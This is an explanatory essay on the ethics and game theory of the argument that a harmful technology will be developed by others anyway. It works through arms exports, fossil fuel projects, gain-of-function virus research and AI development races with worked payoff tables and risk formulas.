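# Should a cooperative actor develop a harmful technology that others will develop anyway?

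## The argument and the terms it uses

People who build or sell harmful things often defend the decision by arguing that if they stopped, a competitor would carry on and the harm would happen anyway. Arms exporters, oil producers, scientists who take jobs in weapons research and companies that develop artificial intelligence all use this argument. Philosophers treat it as a puzzle about acts that seem to make no difference, while economists and game theorists study the situations that give rise to it. Even someone who minds other people's losses almost as much as her own can reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning.

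Suppose that five laboratories can each develop a certain product. The product is worth 1 to the laboratory that makes it. If any of the five goes ahead, everyone together suffers a harm of 1,000, and the harm is the same size whether one laboratory proceeds or all five do. Four of them look set to proceed. The head of the fifth reasons as follows:

1. The harm will occur whether or not I take part.
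2. So my taking part adds no harm.
3. My taking part brings some benefit.
4. An act that adds benefit and no harm is permissible, or even required.
5. So I should proceed.

The world suffers a harm of 1,000 whether or not the fifth laboratory proceeds. The added harm, meaning the harm that occurs if this developer proceeds minus the harm that occurs if it does not, is therefore zero, and any benefit outweighs it. The added harm would still be zero if the total were a million, which is why a small gain seems to be enough. Each of the other four laboratories can reason the same way, and if all five do, they gain 5 between them and cause a loss of 1,000.

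The steps are of different kinds and can fail separately. Premise 1 is a forecast about other people. Premise 2 follows from it only if a fifth product would not increase the harm or make it happen sooner, and if the fifth laboratory's entry would not change what the other four do. Premise 4 is an ethical claim with two versions. If such an act is merely permissible, the laboratory *may* proceed, but the conclusion that it *should* proceed requires the stronger version.

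Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the philosopher Jonathan Glover, gives the everyday form of the argument, using a job in a chemical weapons laboratory as the example. The speaker grants that "it would be better if no one did this sort of thing" but adds that one more person makes no difference. Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) describes the wider group of cases, in which enough people could avoid or reduce a serious harm by choosing differently, yet one person's choosing differently seems to change nothing. In some of these cases the single contribution is tiny, as with the exhaust from one car. The fifth laboratory's product, by contrast, would cause the whole harm by itself, and it makes no difference only because four others would cause it too.

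### Arms exports in 2002

Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, gave a short version of the argument on 25 July 2002. He said Britain could shut down its defence industry if it wanted to, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". *If I don't do it somebody else will*, an essay from Butterflies and Wheels, quotes the remark and credits it to The Mirror. Blair stated premise 1 and left the rest implicit. He did not concede that the exports did harm, so the remark works as a fallback argument that stopping them would achieve nothing even if they did. It also assumes that the substitution rate, the share of a developer's forgone activity that others make up, is 100 per cent.

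On 8 July 2002, the government told Parliament how it would treat British cockpit displays for F-16 aircraft bound for Israel. It gave other reasons: British parts made up less than 1 per cent of the aircraft's value, and cutting them off would damage defence relations with the United States (Hansard, 2002). In November, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a London think tank, listed "If we don't sell, others will" among the export lobby's core arguments. IPPR's *The Missing Link in Labour’s Foreign Policy* (2002) replied that the government did not accept such reasoning about drugs or child pornography, which challenges premise 4. It also challenged premise 1 by pointing to the European Union's code of conduct on arms exports, which Britain had helped to bring about, as a way to change what other sellers do.

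The same report suggests that the benefit can be small. It cites a study, whose authors included two Ministry of Defence economists, which estimated that halving British arms exports would eliminate nearly 49,000 defence jobs and create about 67,000 jobs elsewhere over five years, at lower average wages. If that is right, the country stood to gain little from the trade, though Blair's reasoning does not depend on a large gain.

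The essay in Butterflies and Wheels makes a stronger objection. It argues that even consequentialism, the view that results determine what is right, cannot support the argument, because an act with a bad consequence is wrong even if someone else would have done it. This misdescribes most consequentialists, who compare an act with what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader's question, wrote that utilitarians care about net consequences, so if nobody can prevent an injury, it may be an open question who brings it about.

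### Arguments that resemble it

The export lobby that IPPR describes also argued that the trade sustains jobs, that it gives the seller influence over the customer, and that a sale may be the lesser of two evils. Developers similarly mix their reasons, and three of these should be kept separate from the argument above because they depend on different facts.

"I would do it more safely" is a different argument, because the speaker claims that taking part reduces the harm, whereas premise 2 is only that taking part leaves the harm unchanged. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes an extreme form, in which a company might release a system it considers worse than nothing because it expects its rival's system to be even worse. A laboratory exactly as careless as its competitors could not make this argument, but it could still use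 the five premises.

Another line of thought is "I need the income for good purposes", which raises the benefit in premise 3. If the fifth laboratory earns 1 and gives it to a charity that turns it into 50, the benefit is 50. That is more than the argument needs if the added harm is zero, but far too little if the added harm is 1,000, so the argument still depends on premise 2. The two lines of thought appear together most often in writing on careers, where MacAskill (2014) asks which job a person has most altruistic reason to choose and holds that making a difference is often the dominant consideration.

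The third, "the technology is good on balance", implies that there is no problem. If the product also brought its users benefits worth 2,000, a laboratory could defend making it without mentioning competitors. We can tell the two positions apart by asking whether the speaker would welcome a ban that reliably stopped everybody. Only someone who thinks the technology is good, rather than relying on the five premises alone, has a reason to refuse.

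### Who gains and who pays

How the choice looks to a laboratory depends on how much of the harm lands on it. Let the 1,000 fall in equal shares on 2,000 parties, the five laboratories among them, so that each party loses 0.5. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) models polluting purchases in this way, with the buyer bearing the same share as everyone else. If one laboratory proceeds and the rest hold back, the accounts are these:

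| | That laboratory | The other 1,999 parties | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Harm | −0.5 | −999.5 | −1,000 |
| Net | +0.5 | −999.5 | −999 |

The +1 is the *private benefit*, which is what the developer gains by developing the technology. The 999.5 is a *negative externality*. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, defines this as a cost that developers impose on others. Askell and colleagues give the example of a brake fault in a car, which can injure pedestrians who didn't buy the car. They expect companies to spend too little on preventing harms that the companies don't pay for. A harm that reaches everybody and that nobody can opt out of is a *public bad*, the opposite of a public good such as clean air.

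The harm may also be uncertain. A 1 per cent risk of losing 100,000 carries the same expected loss as a certain loss of 1,000. When a developer creates a risk that other people mostly bear, that risk is called a *risk externality*. Joseph Carlsmith writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the AI risks a less than fully altruistic actor would accept may be quite different from those that society, or future generations, would accept.

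A laboratory that considers only the payoffs in its own column will proceed. If all five proceed, each still ends up with +0.5, because the harm does not grow. The laboratories do not object to this outcome, but people outside the industry lose.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

The laboratories get into trouble with one another if the harm is additive, growing by a fixed amount with each developer. Let every product do a further 1,000 of harm, and so cost each party a further 0.5. A self-interested laboratory then faces these results:

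| | No other proceeds | Two others proceed | All four others proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Proceed | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Proceeding is better by 0.5 in every column. But each actor loses 1.5 if all five proceed, and nothing if all five hold back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all prefer joint restraint to joint defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out such a game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only its own move. The only one in this table is the outcome in which all five proceed.

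The original example has a different structure. There the harm is a threshold harm: it occurs in full once one developer proceeds and does not grow with further developers. Suppose too that each laboratory counts everyone's losses as fully as its own. Leaving aside the other laboratories' small gains, which its choice does not affect, it sees this:

| | All four others hold back | At least one other proceeds |
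|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −1,000 |
| Proceed | −999 | −999 |

Now the best move depends on what the others do. If they all hold back, this laboratory should too; if even one proceeds, this laboratory does better by 1 if it also proceeds. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or desert one another for a hare. It has two Nash equilibria, everyone holding back and everyone proceeding, and everyone prefers the first. The five-premise argument correctly compares the payoffs in the right-hand column, and premise 1 is the claim that this column describes the laboratory's situation.

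How confident a laboratory must be that the others will hold back depends on the stakes. The encyclopedia describes a lake that a single polluter would spoil, and suggests that if each of many neighbours is as likely as not to pollute, only "a very trusting fool" would hold back. In its stag hunt example, the stag is worth 4 and the hare 3, so a hunter needs to be more than 75 per cent confident that his partner will also hunt the stag. The laboratory needs much less confidence. If each of the other four laboratories is as likely as not to hold back, all four do so one time in sixteen. Holding back then has an expected result of −937.5, against −999 for proceeding, so holding back is clearly better.

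Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem so that it includes stag hunts. A stricter definition, which they take from Jon Elster, excludes them because it requires that each player gain by defecting regardless of what others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each player gain by defecting "given what we expect others will do". Under their definition, five laboratories that would all gladly hold back if the others did can still have a collective action problem, because each expects the others to go ahead.

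### Altruistic and cooperative actors

An *altruistic* actor counts other people's losses nearly as heavily as its own. A *cooperative* actor does its part in the arrangement that would be best for all, if others do theirs. An actor can be one without being the other, because altruism concerns what it cares about and cooperation concerns how it chooses.

The laboratories in the stag hunt above are already altruistic. If five of them are each convinced that the others will proceed, all five will proceed, and each will have made the best choice available given what the others did. The philosopher Donald Regan built a theory around this difficulty in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). In his standard case, which *Co-operative Utilitarianism* retells, two people, Whiff and Poof, can each push a button or not. The best result comes if both push. The result is worth 6 if neither pushes and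 nothing if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given the other's choice, but together they have missed the best result.

*Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) also points out that simply doing what would be best if everyone did it does not solve the problem, because it can fail when nobody else follows the same rule. Someone who pushes alone reduces the outcome from 6 to 0. Regan wanted a theory whose followers, however many they are, produce the best result they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. This is why the definition includes the condition "if others do theirs". If two of the five laboratories are certain to launch, the other three break no cooperative arrangement by recognising that their restraint cannot prevent a threshold harm.

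Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* gives a political example of the same gap. Henry and his university friends want to improve the world. Each learns that political reform would do great good but needs many people and will probably fail, so each takes a well-paid job and gives to charity instead. Their decisions help to bring about the failure they expected. Hayward concludes that utilitarians should recognise reasons that apply to people as a team as well as those that apply to each person individually.

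Altruism can also require restraint when cooperation does not. When harm is additive, an altruistic laboratory holds back even if all the others proceed, because its own product would do 1,000 of harm for a gain of 1. A laboratory that cares only about itself might still cooperate, holding back while the others do because 0 is better than −1.5, but it would launch its product once they stopped.

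## How much harm one more developer adds

The fifth laboratory's second premise is that it adds no harm by taking part. Whether this is true depends on how the harms from several developers combine. One product may do all the damage, or each additional product may add to it, and the formula for the added harm differs between these cases. For simplicity, the formulas below hold the other developers' behaviour fixed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so a newcomer can also make its competitors more dangerous. We first assume that the laboratory is fully altruistic.

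### When one developer is enough

With a threshold harm, the fifth laboratory adds no harm if somebody else is certain to proceed. It can rarely be certain of that, so it needs to estimate *q*, the probability that nobody else would cause the harm if it held back. Its expected added harm is *qH*, where *H* is the total loss. Proceeding makes sense only if the private benefit *b* is larger than *qH*, or equivalently if *q* is below *b/H*.

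With *b* = 1 and *H* = 1,000, the break-even value of *q* is 0.001, so the laboratory must be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the harm will come anyway.

Competitors often stop for the same reason, which makes it more likely that all of them hold back. If each of four rivals has a 90 per cent chance of proceeding, and they decide independently, the chance *q* that all four hold back is one in 10,000. The laboratory then expects to add 0.1 of harm and goes ahead. But suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a law in the country where all four work, or an alarming result that all four take seriously, stops them all and leaves the laboratory free to act. Then *q* is at least 1 per cent and the expected added harm is at least 10, however many more rivals are in the same position.

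A small error in *q* can therefore change the answer. A laboratory that puts *q* at 0.05 per cent expects to add 0.5 of harm, and proceeds. If the true figure is 0.5 per cent, it adds 5 and should have held back. To avoid this mistake, the laboratory would have to distinguish being 99.95 per cent sure of what its competitors will do from being 99.5 per cent sure, and few people can forecast that precisely. Doubt about the estimate can also be a reason to hold back. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that *q* is 0.01 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent, should act on the average of about 0.5 per cent, nearly all of which comes from the less likely case.

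Once the laboratory has any chance of being decisive, it needs to be more certain that it won't be as the total loss grows. If *H* is a million and the benefit is still 1, the laboratory must be more than 99.9999 per cent sure that its work won't be decisive for the benefit to outweigh the expected harm.

### When each developer adds its own harm

If the harm is additive, the fifth laboratory adds all of its own product's damage, *h*, whether it has four competitors or none. The argument therefore fails at the second premise, even if the laboratory is right that the other four will proceed.

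Carbon dioxide comes close to this form. Climate scientists have established that temperature rises in nearly a straight line with total emissions, by about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Companies that extract fossil fuels often describe their own share as too small to count, and the developers of the Scarborough gas project off north-west Australia had rated the effect of its emissions as "negligible for all receptors". Abram, Maher and colleagues tested that description in *Quantifying the regional to global climate impacts of individual fossil fuel projects* and calculated that the project's 876 million tonnes would add about 0.00039 °C. No instrument could detect such a change, but there is no known amount of emissions below which the relationship stops holding.

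Abram and colleagues' best estimate is that this much warming would expose 516,000 more people to unprecedented heat and cause 484 more heat-related deaths in Europe by the end of the century, with a likely range of 88 to 1,324. Milder winters would also prevent some deaths from cold, which reduces the net European increase to 118. The range for that figure is from 161 fewer deaths to 851 more, so total European deaths could rise or fall. The count leaves out the hot, poorer countries that suffer most, because their health data aren't good enough. The warming estimate is much more certain than the death estimate, and it is enough to show that the project's contribution is not zero.

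*The mortality cost of carbon* estimates that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, roughly the lifetime emissions of three or four Americans, will cause one expected death worldwide by 2100. The estimate assumes that the world warms by 4.1 °C. On this approach, a decision depends on how many deaths a little more warming would add, which is the slope of the curve that relates deaths to temperature. If the curve gets steeper as the world warms, other people's emissions make each extra tonne more harmful, which gives a producer a reason for restraint.

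The gas producer could also reply that customers would otherwise buy the fuel elsewhere. With a substitution rate of *s*, the added harm is (1 − *s*)*h*. If other suppliers would replace 90 per cent of Scarborough's gas with equally polluting fuel, the project would add about 88 million tonnes of emissions rather than 876 million, and about 48 heat-related deaths in Europe rather than 484. For the fifth laboratory, with *h* at 1,000, the added harm equals the benefit of 1 when the substitution rate is 99.9 per cent. At 99 per cent, which many people would treat as certainty, the laboratory still adds 10 units of harm for 1 unit of benefit.

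The formula assumes that each replacement unit does as much harm as the unit it replaces. If each did a quarter more harm, a substitution rate of 80 per cent would cancel the gain from holding back, and at any higher rate holding back would increase total harm. This can happen when the replacement is a dirtier fuel or comes from a more careless rival, but the developer needs evidence of how harmful the replacement would be as well as how much of it there would be.

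### Risks that developers run separately

Many technologies do no harm unless something goes wrong. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing the same disaster. The fifth laboratory makes a difference only if the other four all avoid the disaster, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65.6 per cent. The fifth therefore adds about two thirds of its own 10 per cent risk, or 6.6 percentage points, which raises the total risk from 34.4 to about 41 per cent.

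In general, with a risk *r* for each developer and *k* others, the added risk is *r*(1 − *r*)^*k*. Multiplying it by the loss from the disaster gives the expected added harm. For a loss of 1,000 and four other laboratories, the results are these:

| Risk per laboratory | Risk from the other four | Risk the fifth adds | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0996% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.96% | 9.6 |
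| 10% | 34.4% | 6.6% | 66 |
| 50% | 93.8% | 3.1% | 31 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.009% | 0.09 |

With a benefit of 1, a fully altruistic laboratory proceeds only at the two ends of the table, when the risk is below about 0.1 per cent or above about 81 per cent. The technology is nearly safe at the low end, and at the high end the other four developers have almost certainly caused the disaster already, so the case is again one of threshold harm. At the risks in between, the presence of four competitors does not justify proceeding.

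In research on dangerous viruses, one more laboratory adds nearly as much risk as it would if no others were doing the work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* notes that one facility's risk in one year is likely to be low, while the risk across many facilities and years is much higher. As of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals.

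The risk from each laboratory is disputed. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that give pathogens new abilities, reports Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate that each laboratory has a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a pandemic that would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the upper figure, a fifteenth laboratory would add 0.0986 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic, so the presence of the other 14 would reduce the risk it adds by less than one seventieth. The virologist Ron Fouchier used the same accident data but allowed for the special precautions in his own work, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years. If he is right, such a laboratory adds almost no harm because of its precautions, and this would be true even if it were the only one in the world.

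The risks from different developers may not be independent, because several developers may share the same flaw. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one lit candle will burn down the whole building, and if it isn't, no number of candles will, so a second candle adds no danger once the first is lit. The candles represent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors. This might turn out to be disastrous no matter who starts it, or not disastrous at all. Carlsmith also notes, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated because all of them face the same underlying technical problem.

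If the laboratories' products share a flaw, each extra laboratory adds less risk, but the altruistic laboratory can go ahead only if that flaw accounts for nearly all of the danger. Suppose each laboratory's risk is still 10 per cent, but half of it comes from a flaw that would ruin every product and half from the laboratory's own mistakes. The fifth laboratory then adds about 4 percentage points of risk rather than 6.6, which means an expected harm of 40 for a benefit of 1. The added harm falls below 1 only if about 99 per cent or more of each laboratory's risk comes from the shared flaw.

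### Harm that comes sooner

Even when a harm is certain to happen, a developer can add to it by making it start earlier. Suppose a product does 50 units of harm a year, counted across everyone, from its release until a defence is ready, and the defence will be ready in twenty years whatever happens. If a laboratory releases the product today, the total harm is 1,000 units. If its rivals would otherwise release it a year from now, holding back prevents 50 of those units. If releasing the product brings a benefit of 1 unit, an altruistic laboratory could justify releasing it only about a week before its rivals would.

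The delay matters even more if the danger shrinks with time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, representing progress in safety research or in the readiness of institutions. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and a wider gap never makes it less likely. If a firm is two units above the threshold, the threshold rises by half a unit a year, and neither firm goes further, the danger disappears after four years. Now suppose the firm's rival would have taken those four years to reach the same level. By reaching it today, the firm exposes everyone to a risk that would not have existed if the rival had got there first.

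### Selfish and partly altruistic developers

Nobody gives other people's losses exactly full weight. Let *a* be the weight a developer gives them, from 0 if it is selfish to 1 if it is fully altruistic. In the earlier example, 0.5 of the loss of 1,000 fell on the laboratory and 999.5 on everybody else, so the laboratory counts the loss as 0.5 + 999.5*a*. Let *x* be the fraction of the full harm that the laboratory expects to add, which is *q* for a threshold harm, 1 for an additive one, 1 − *s* where others replace part of it, and *r*(1 − *r*)^*k* for separate risks. The laboratory proceeds if its benefit of 1 exceeds *x*(0.5 + 999.5*a*).

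| Weight on others' losses (*a*) | What it counts of a loss of 1,000 | It proceeds if *x* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | no limit: it always proceeds |
| 1% | 10.5 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 100.5 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 500.3 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The selfish laboratory would proceed even if it were alone, so it doesn't need the argument that others will develop the technology anyway. The expected loss to others, 999.5*x*, is the laboratory's externality, or risk externality, and *a* is the fraction of that loss that the developer takes into account.

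A developer that would add the full harm needs very little altruism to hold back. In the example, a weight of just over one two-thousandth is enough. But a laboratory with a weight of 1 per cent, which would never cause the disaster alone, goes ahead in the case of five separate 10 per cent risks, because it would add only 6.6 per cent. For a developer that is already largely altruistic, judging *x* correctly matters more than becoming more altruistic. Moving from half weight to full weight halves the limit, while two reasonable estimates of *q* can easily differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

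The number of people exposed also matters. Conitzer analyzes a two-player game in which starting recursive self-improvement is worth 1 to whoever starts it, and each start does equal expected damage to both players. If the damage to each is 1/4, even a full altruist starts, because the gain of 1 exceeds the combined loss of 1/2. If it is 3/2, even a selfish player refuses. At 3/4, a selfish player starts, but a player who gives the other's loss more than a third of the weight of their own does not. Adding bystanders who bear damage and gain nothing would lower that threshold considerably.

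Carlsmith compares risky AI systems with carbon emissions, but notes that an emitter hardly feels the effect of its own emissions, while a serious AI disaster could kill the people who decided to release the system. That gives even selfish developers a reason to be careful. The reason is weaker than it looks, because one decision may raise the overall risk only slightly, and some people have always been willing to risk their lives for power, glory or discovery. Companies can also lose only so much, so, as Askell and colleagues observe, a firm may give too little weight to catastrophes that cost more than it could pay.

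### Why competitors count only the increment

Suppose that a developer would lose 100 in a disaster and gain 5 by getting ahead of its rival. Its system carries a 22 per cent risk of the disaster. If it were alone, its expected loss would be 22, and it would hold back. Now suppose that a rival is about to release a system with a 20 per cent risk, that only the system released first can do harm, and that our developer can be first. Releasing first raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 22 per cent. This adds 2 to the developer's expected loss, which is less than the 5 it gains, so it proceeds.

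The subtraction is correct, and an altruist should make it too, but the developer may be multiplying the 2 points by the wrong loss. If everyone's combined loss from the disaster would be 100,000, the extra risk adds an expected loss of 2,000, and an altruist holds back. The subtraction also assumes that the rival's system will do no harm once ours is ahead. If the rival releases its system as well, and the two fail independently, our developer adds 22 per cent of the remaining 80 per cent, or 17.6 points. Even the selfish developer should then stay out, because the expected loss is 17.6 and the gain is only 5.

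One more developer adds no expected harm if the chance of disaster is the same whoever deploys. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows that a catastrophe harming every player equally then cancels out of the comparison between deploying first and waiting. Making the catastrophe ten times worse changes neither player's timing. Each of the model's two players counts only its own loss, which is half of society's, so both deploy too early from society's point of view. The loss cancels only if a rival is already pressing ahead, as Tan assumes, and the risk is exactly the same whichever player deploys. If one player's entry raised the chance of disaster by one percentage point, 1 per cent of the loss would stay in the comparison, and a large enough loss would outweigh the benefit of deploying first.

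Risk that remains after everyone stops has a similar effect. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) first assume that danger comes only from pushing a technology further, so stopping removes it. A firm deciding whether to continue then weighs its gains against the whole current risk. They also consider a technology that leaves a permanent background danger. Stopping no longer removes the existing risk, so a firm weighs its gains only against the further permanent risk it would create. In that case, a uniformly higher danger makes the race last longer, because the firms have less of a future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. The factor (1 − *r*)^*k* in the formula for separate risks works the same way, and it applies to altruists too, because anyone's restraint can save less when others are more likely to destroy everything.

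### Technologies that fit more than one form

Emissions are the clearest case because each additional ton adds to warming, and the argument is mainly about whether one producer's emissions replace another's. A dangerous pathogen design is more mixed. Once one group has published the design, nobody can take it back, and publishing it again adds little. Misuse by readers is therefore a threshold harm, and a scientist who expects others to publish soon may have only a small chance of being decisive. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) describes letters in which 22 virologists announced their interest in making another strain of bird flu spread through the air between mammals. With that many people interested, any one of them could say that someone else would soon produce the knowledge.

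Each new set of experiments adds its own chance of a laboratory accident, whatever other scientists do. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* roughly compares this danger with deliberate misuse. It starts from an estimate that accidents in American research of this kind have a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a global pandemic each year, then doubles the figure because misuse seemed about as serious as accidents. Including research in other countries brings the total to between 0.016 and 0.8 per cent a year. Half of that risk comes from accidents, and it would remain even if other people's publications would have made all of the misuse possible anyway. A scientist could defend publishing a result on the grounds that others would publish it anyway, apart from the harm of publishing it sooner, but this would not justify the experiments that produced it.

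People disagree about how much another developer adds to the harm from an AI system that might escape human control. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the risk depends only on the most advanced firm's technology, so a firm that stays behind the leader adds none. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result by assuming that the first superintelligent system will defeat or prevent all later ones. If both sides are equally likely to make their systems safe, a second entrant changes who may win but not the chance of disaster. The author adds in a comment that if the losing side's system can also cause a disaster and the risk is high enough, each side does better to refrain even if the other goes ahead.

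Fudenberg and Koh themselves raise the possibility that a second firm close to the frontier matters almost as much as the leader. Carlsmith describes something nearer to additive harm, in which many systems with different owners each do limited damage that together amounts to a catastrophe. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between risks that add up and risks that don't, and in his example the difference can change a selfish player's decision. If the expected damage to each player is 3/2 and the damage adds up, a selfish player refuses to start whatever the other does. But if a second start does no further damage, the same player gains 1 by joining a rival that has already started.

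A laboratory that cannot tell which account is right has to allow for both. Suppose one rival is certain to proceed, each system has a 10 per cent risk of causing a disaster, the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm in total, and taking part brings a benefit of 1 unit. If only the leading system matters, and the laboratory is no more dangerous than its rival, its taking part adds no risk. If the two systems can fail independently, it raises the risk of disaster from 10 to 19 per cent, which adds 90 units of expected harm. A fully altruistic laboratory would therefore have to be about 99 per cent sure that only the leading system matters before taking part.

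## What happens when all the developers are well-meaning

To estimate how much harm it would add, a laboratory has to forecast what the other laboratories will do. If the others are just as well-meaning, they are trying to forecast its decision too. Five fully altruistic laboratories facing a threshold harm are in a stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium for all of them to refrain and also for all of them to develop the technology.

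If the technology causes a total harm of 1,000 and each laboratory that proceeds adds a benefit of 1, universal restraint is worth 0 and development by all five laboratories is worth −995. All five agree that restraint is better. They can still all develop the technology, without any of them being greedy, if each correctly expects the others to proceed.

### How much doubt is enough

Suppose there are *n* developers, and each of the others proceeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that all *n* − 1 of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which is this developer's chance of being decisive. An altruist proceeds if the benefit *b* is larger than that chance multiplied by the harm *H*. Solving for *p* gives the condition:

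*p* > 1 − (*b*/*H*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

The right-hand side is the tipping belief. If a developer thinks each of the others has a higher probability than this of proceeding, the developer will proceed too.

| Number of developers | Tipping belief if the harm is 1,000 times the benefit | Tipping belief if it is a million times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 5 | 82% | 97% |
| 10 | 54% | 78% |
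| 50 | 13% | 25% |
| 100 | 7% | 13% |

Altruistic developers can hold back despite serious doubts about one another if there are five of them, but not if there are fifty. If each of the fifty is 85 per cent sure that each of the others will hold back, the chance that all the other 49 do so is about one in 2,900, and all fifty proceed. The tipping belief is the chance of each other developer proceeding above which a developer proceeds too. For fifty developers, making the harm a thousand times larger raises it only from 13 to 25 per cent.

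A developer can pass the tipping point without suspecting anyone's motives. It may be certain that the other 49 are altruists and still think each has a 15 per cent chance of proceeding, because it suspects that they have similar doubts about one another. These doubts can be self-fulfilling, since they give each developer a reason to proceed. However, the formula assumes that the developers decide independently, and a law that might stop all of them at once would strengthen the case for restraint.

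### One developer who will not stop

Suppose four altruistic laboratories believe that a fifth will launch whatever they do. If they are right and the harm is a threshold harm, holding back protects no one, so they should go ahead. If the fifth was bluffing, they cause the disaster they thought was inevitable. If the four trust one another completely but think there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the fifth will stop, each would add 5 units of expected harm by launching, so all four should hold back.

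When harm is additive, the four altruists hold back whatever the fifth developer does, and the total harm is 1,000 rather than 5,000. If all five are altruists, the only equilibrium is for all of them to hold back, so doubts about the others cannot give any of them a reason to develop the technology. The decision is the same if each developer instead adds a separate 10 per cent risk.

### Regan's argument

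The possibility that everyone acts rightly and the group still does badly is the subject of Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. He starts from act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have had better consequences. The full values in the case of Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or not, are these:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
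|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Holding back is the laboratories' equivalent of pushing. If neither man pushes, both have done what act-utilitarianism requires, yet the world is 4 units worse off than it could have been. Regan calls the theory "indeterminate" in such cases because everyone can satisfy it in more than one way, and some ways are worse than others.

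The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that two rational people of goodwill who know they share an aim will choose the best combination of actions. Regan agrees that pushing is the obvious thing to do, but replies that this answer comes from common sense, not from act-utilitarianism. If Poof fails to push, for whatever reason, act-utilitarianism requires Whiff not to push either.

Someone might argue instead that because the two men are in the same position, the theory must require the same act of both, and so must require both to push, since that is better than neither pushing. Regan answers with another case, in which the result is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does, so the best result requires them to act differently.

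Another reply, which works only for some payoffs, is that Whiff knows nothing about Poof and so should treat Poof as equally likely to push or not. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has 3, so both push. But if the result were worth 5 when Whiff alone pushes, with everything else unchanged, the same reasoning would lead Whiff to push and Poof not to, and they would get 5 rather than 10.

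They could also promise each other to push. Regan thinks this does not solve the problem, because Whiff should still keep the promise if Poof keeps it and break it if Poof breaks it. That is a convincing answer to Regan's question, which is what makes an act right given what the other person actually does. But a laboratory has to decide before it knows what the others will do. In the original case, Whiff should push if he is more than 37.5 per cent confident that Poof will, so a promise that raises his confidence from 30 to 50 per cent changes what he should do, even though it changes none of the payoffs. Regan doubts that a promise would have this effect between two people who keep promises only when keeping them is best.

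In Regan's own remedy, each person first finds out who else is willing and able to cooperate, then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. Regan proves that no theory that only specifies which act to perform can guarantee the best group result however many people follow it, so he includes a procedure in his. With a threshold harm, the five laboratories would hold back if all were willing to cooperate, but if one was not, the other four would proceed.

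Jonathan Harrison had objected that an earlier version of this idea, by Roy Harrod, was circular or contradictory. Whether I am willing to cooperate may depend on whether you are, and vice versa. Regan spends two difficult chapters arguing that the procedure is logically sound. It is harder to answer the practical objection that competing developers keep secrets, and that finding out which of them would cooperate may be no easier than predicting what they will do. Regan says his main concern is theory rather than practice, and admits that carrying out the procedure can have consequences that his test of a good theory leaves out.

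### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Regan also shows that the best pattern of behaviour is always one in which everyone satisfies act-utilitarianism, because if everyone ranks the outcomes in the same way, nobody can improve on the best outcome by changing only their own act. Altruists who agree about what is good can get stuck in a bad equilibrium, but they cannot be in a prisoner's dilemma with one another, which requires players to want different things.

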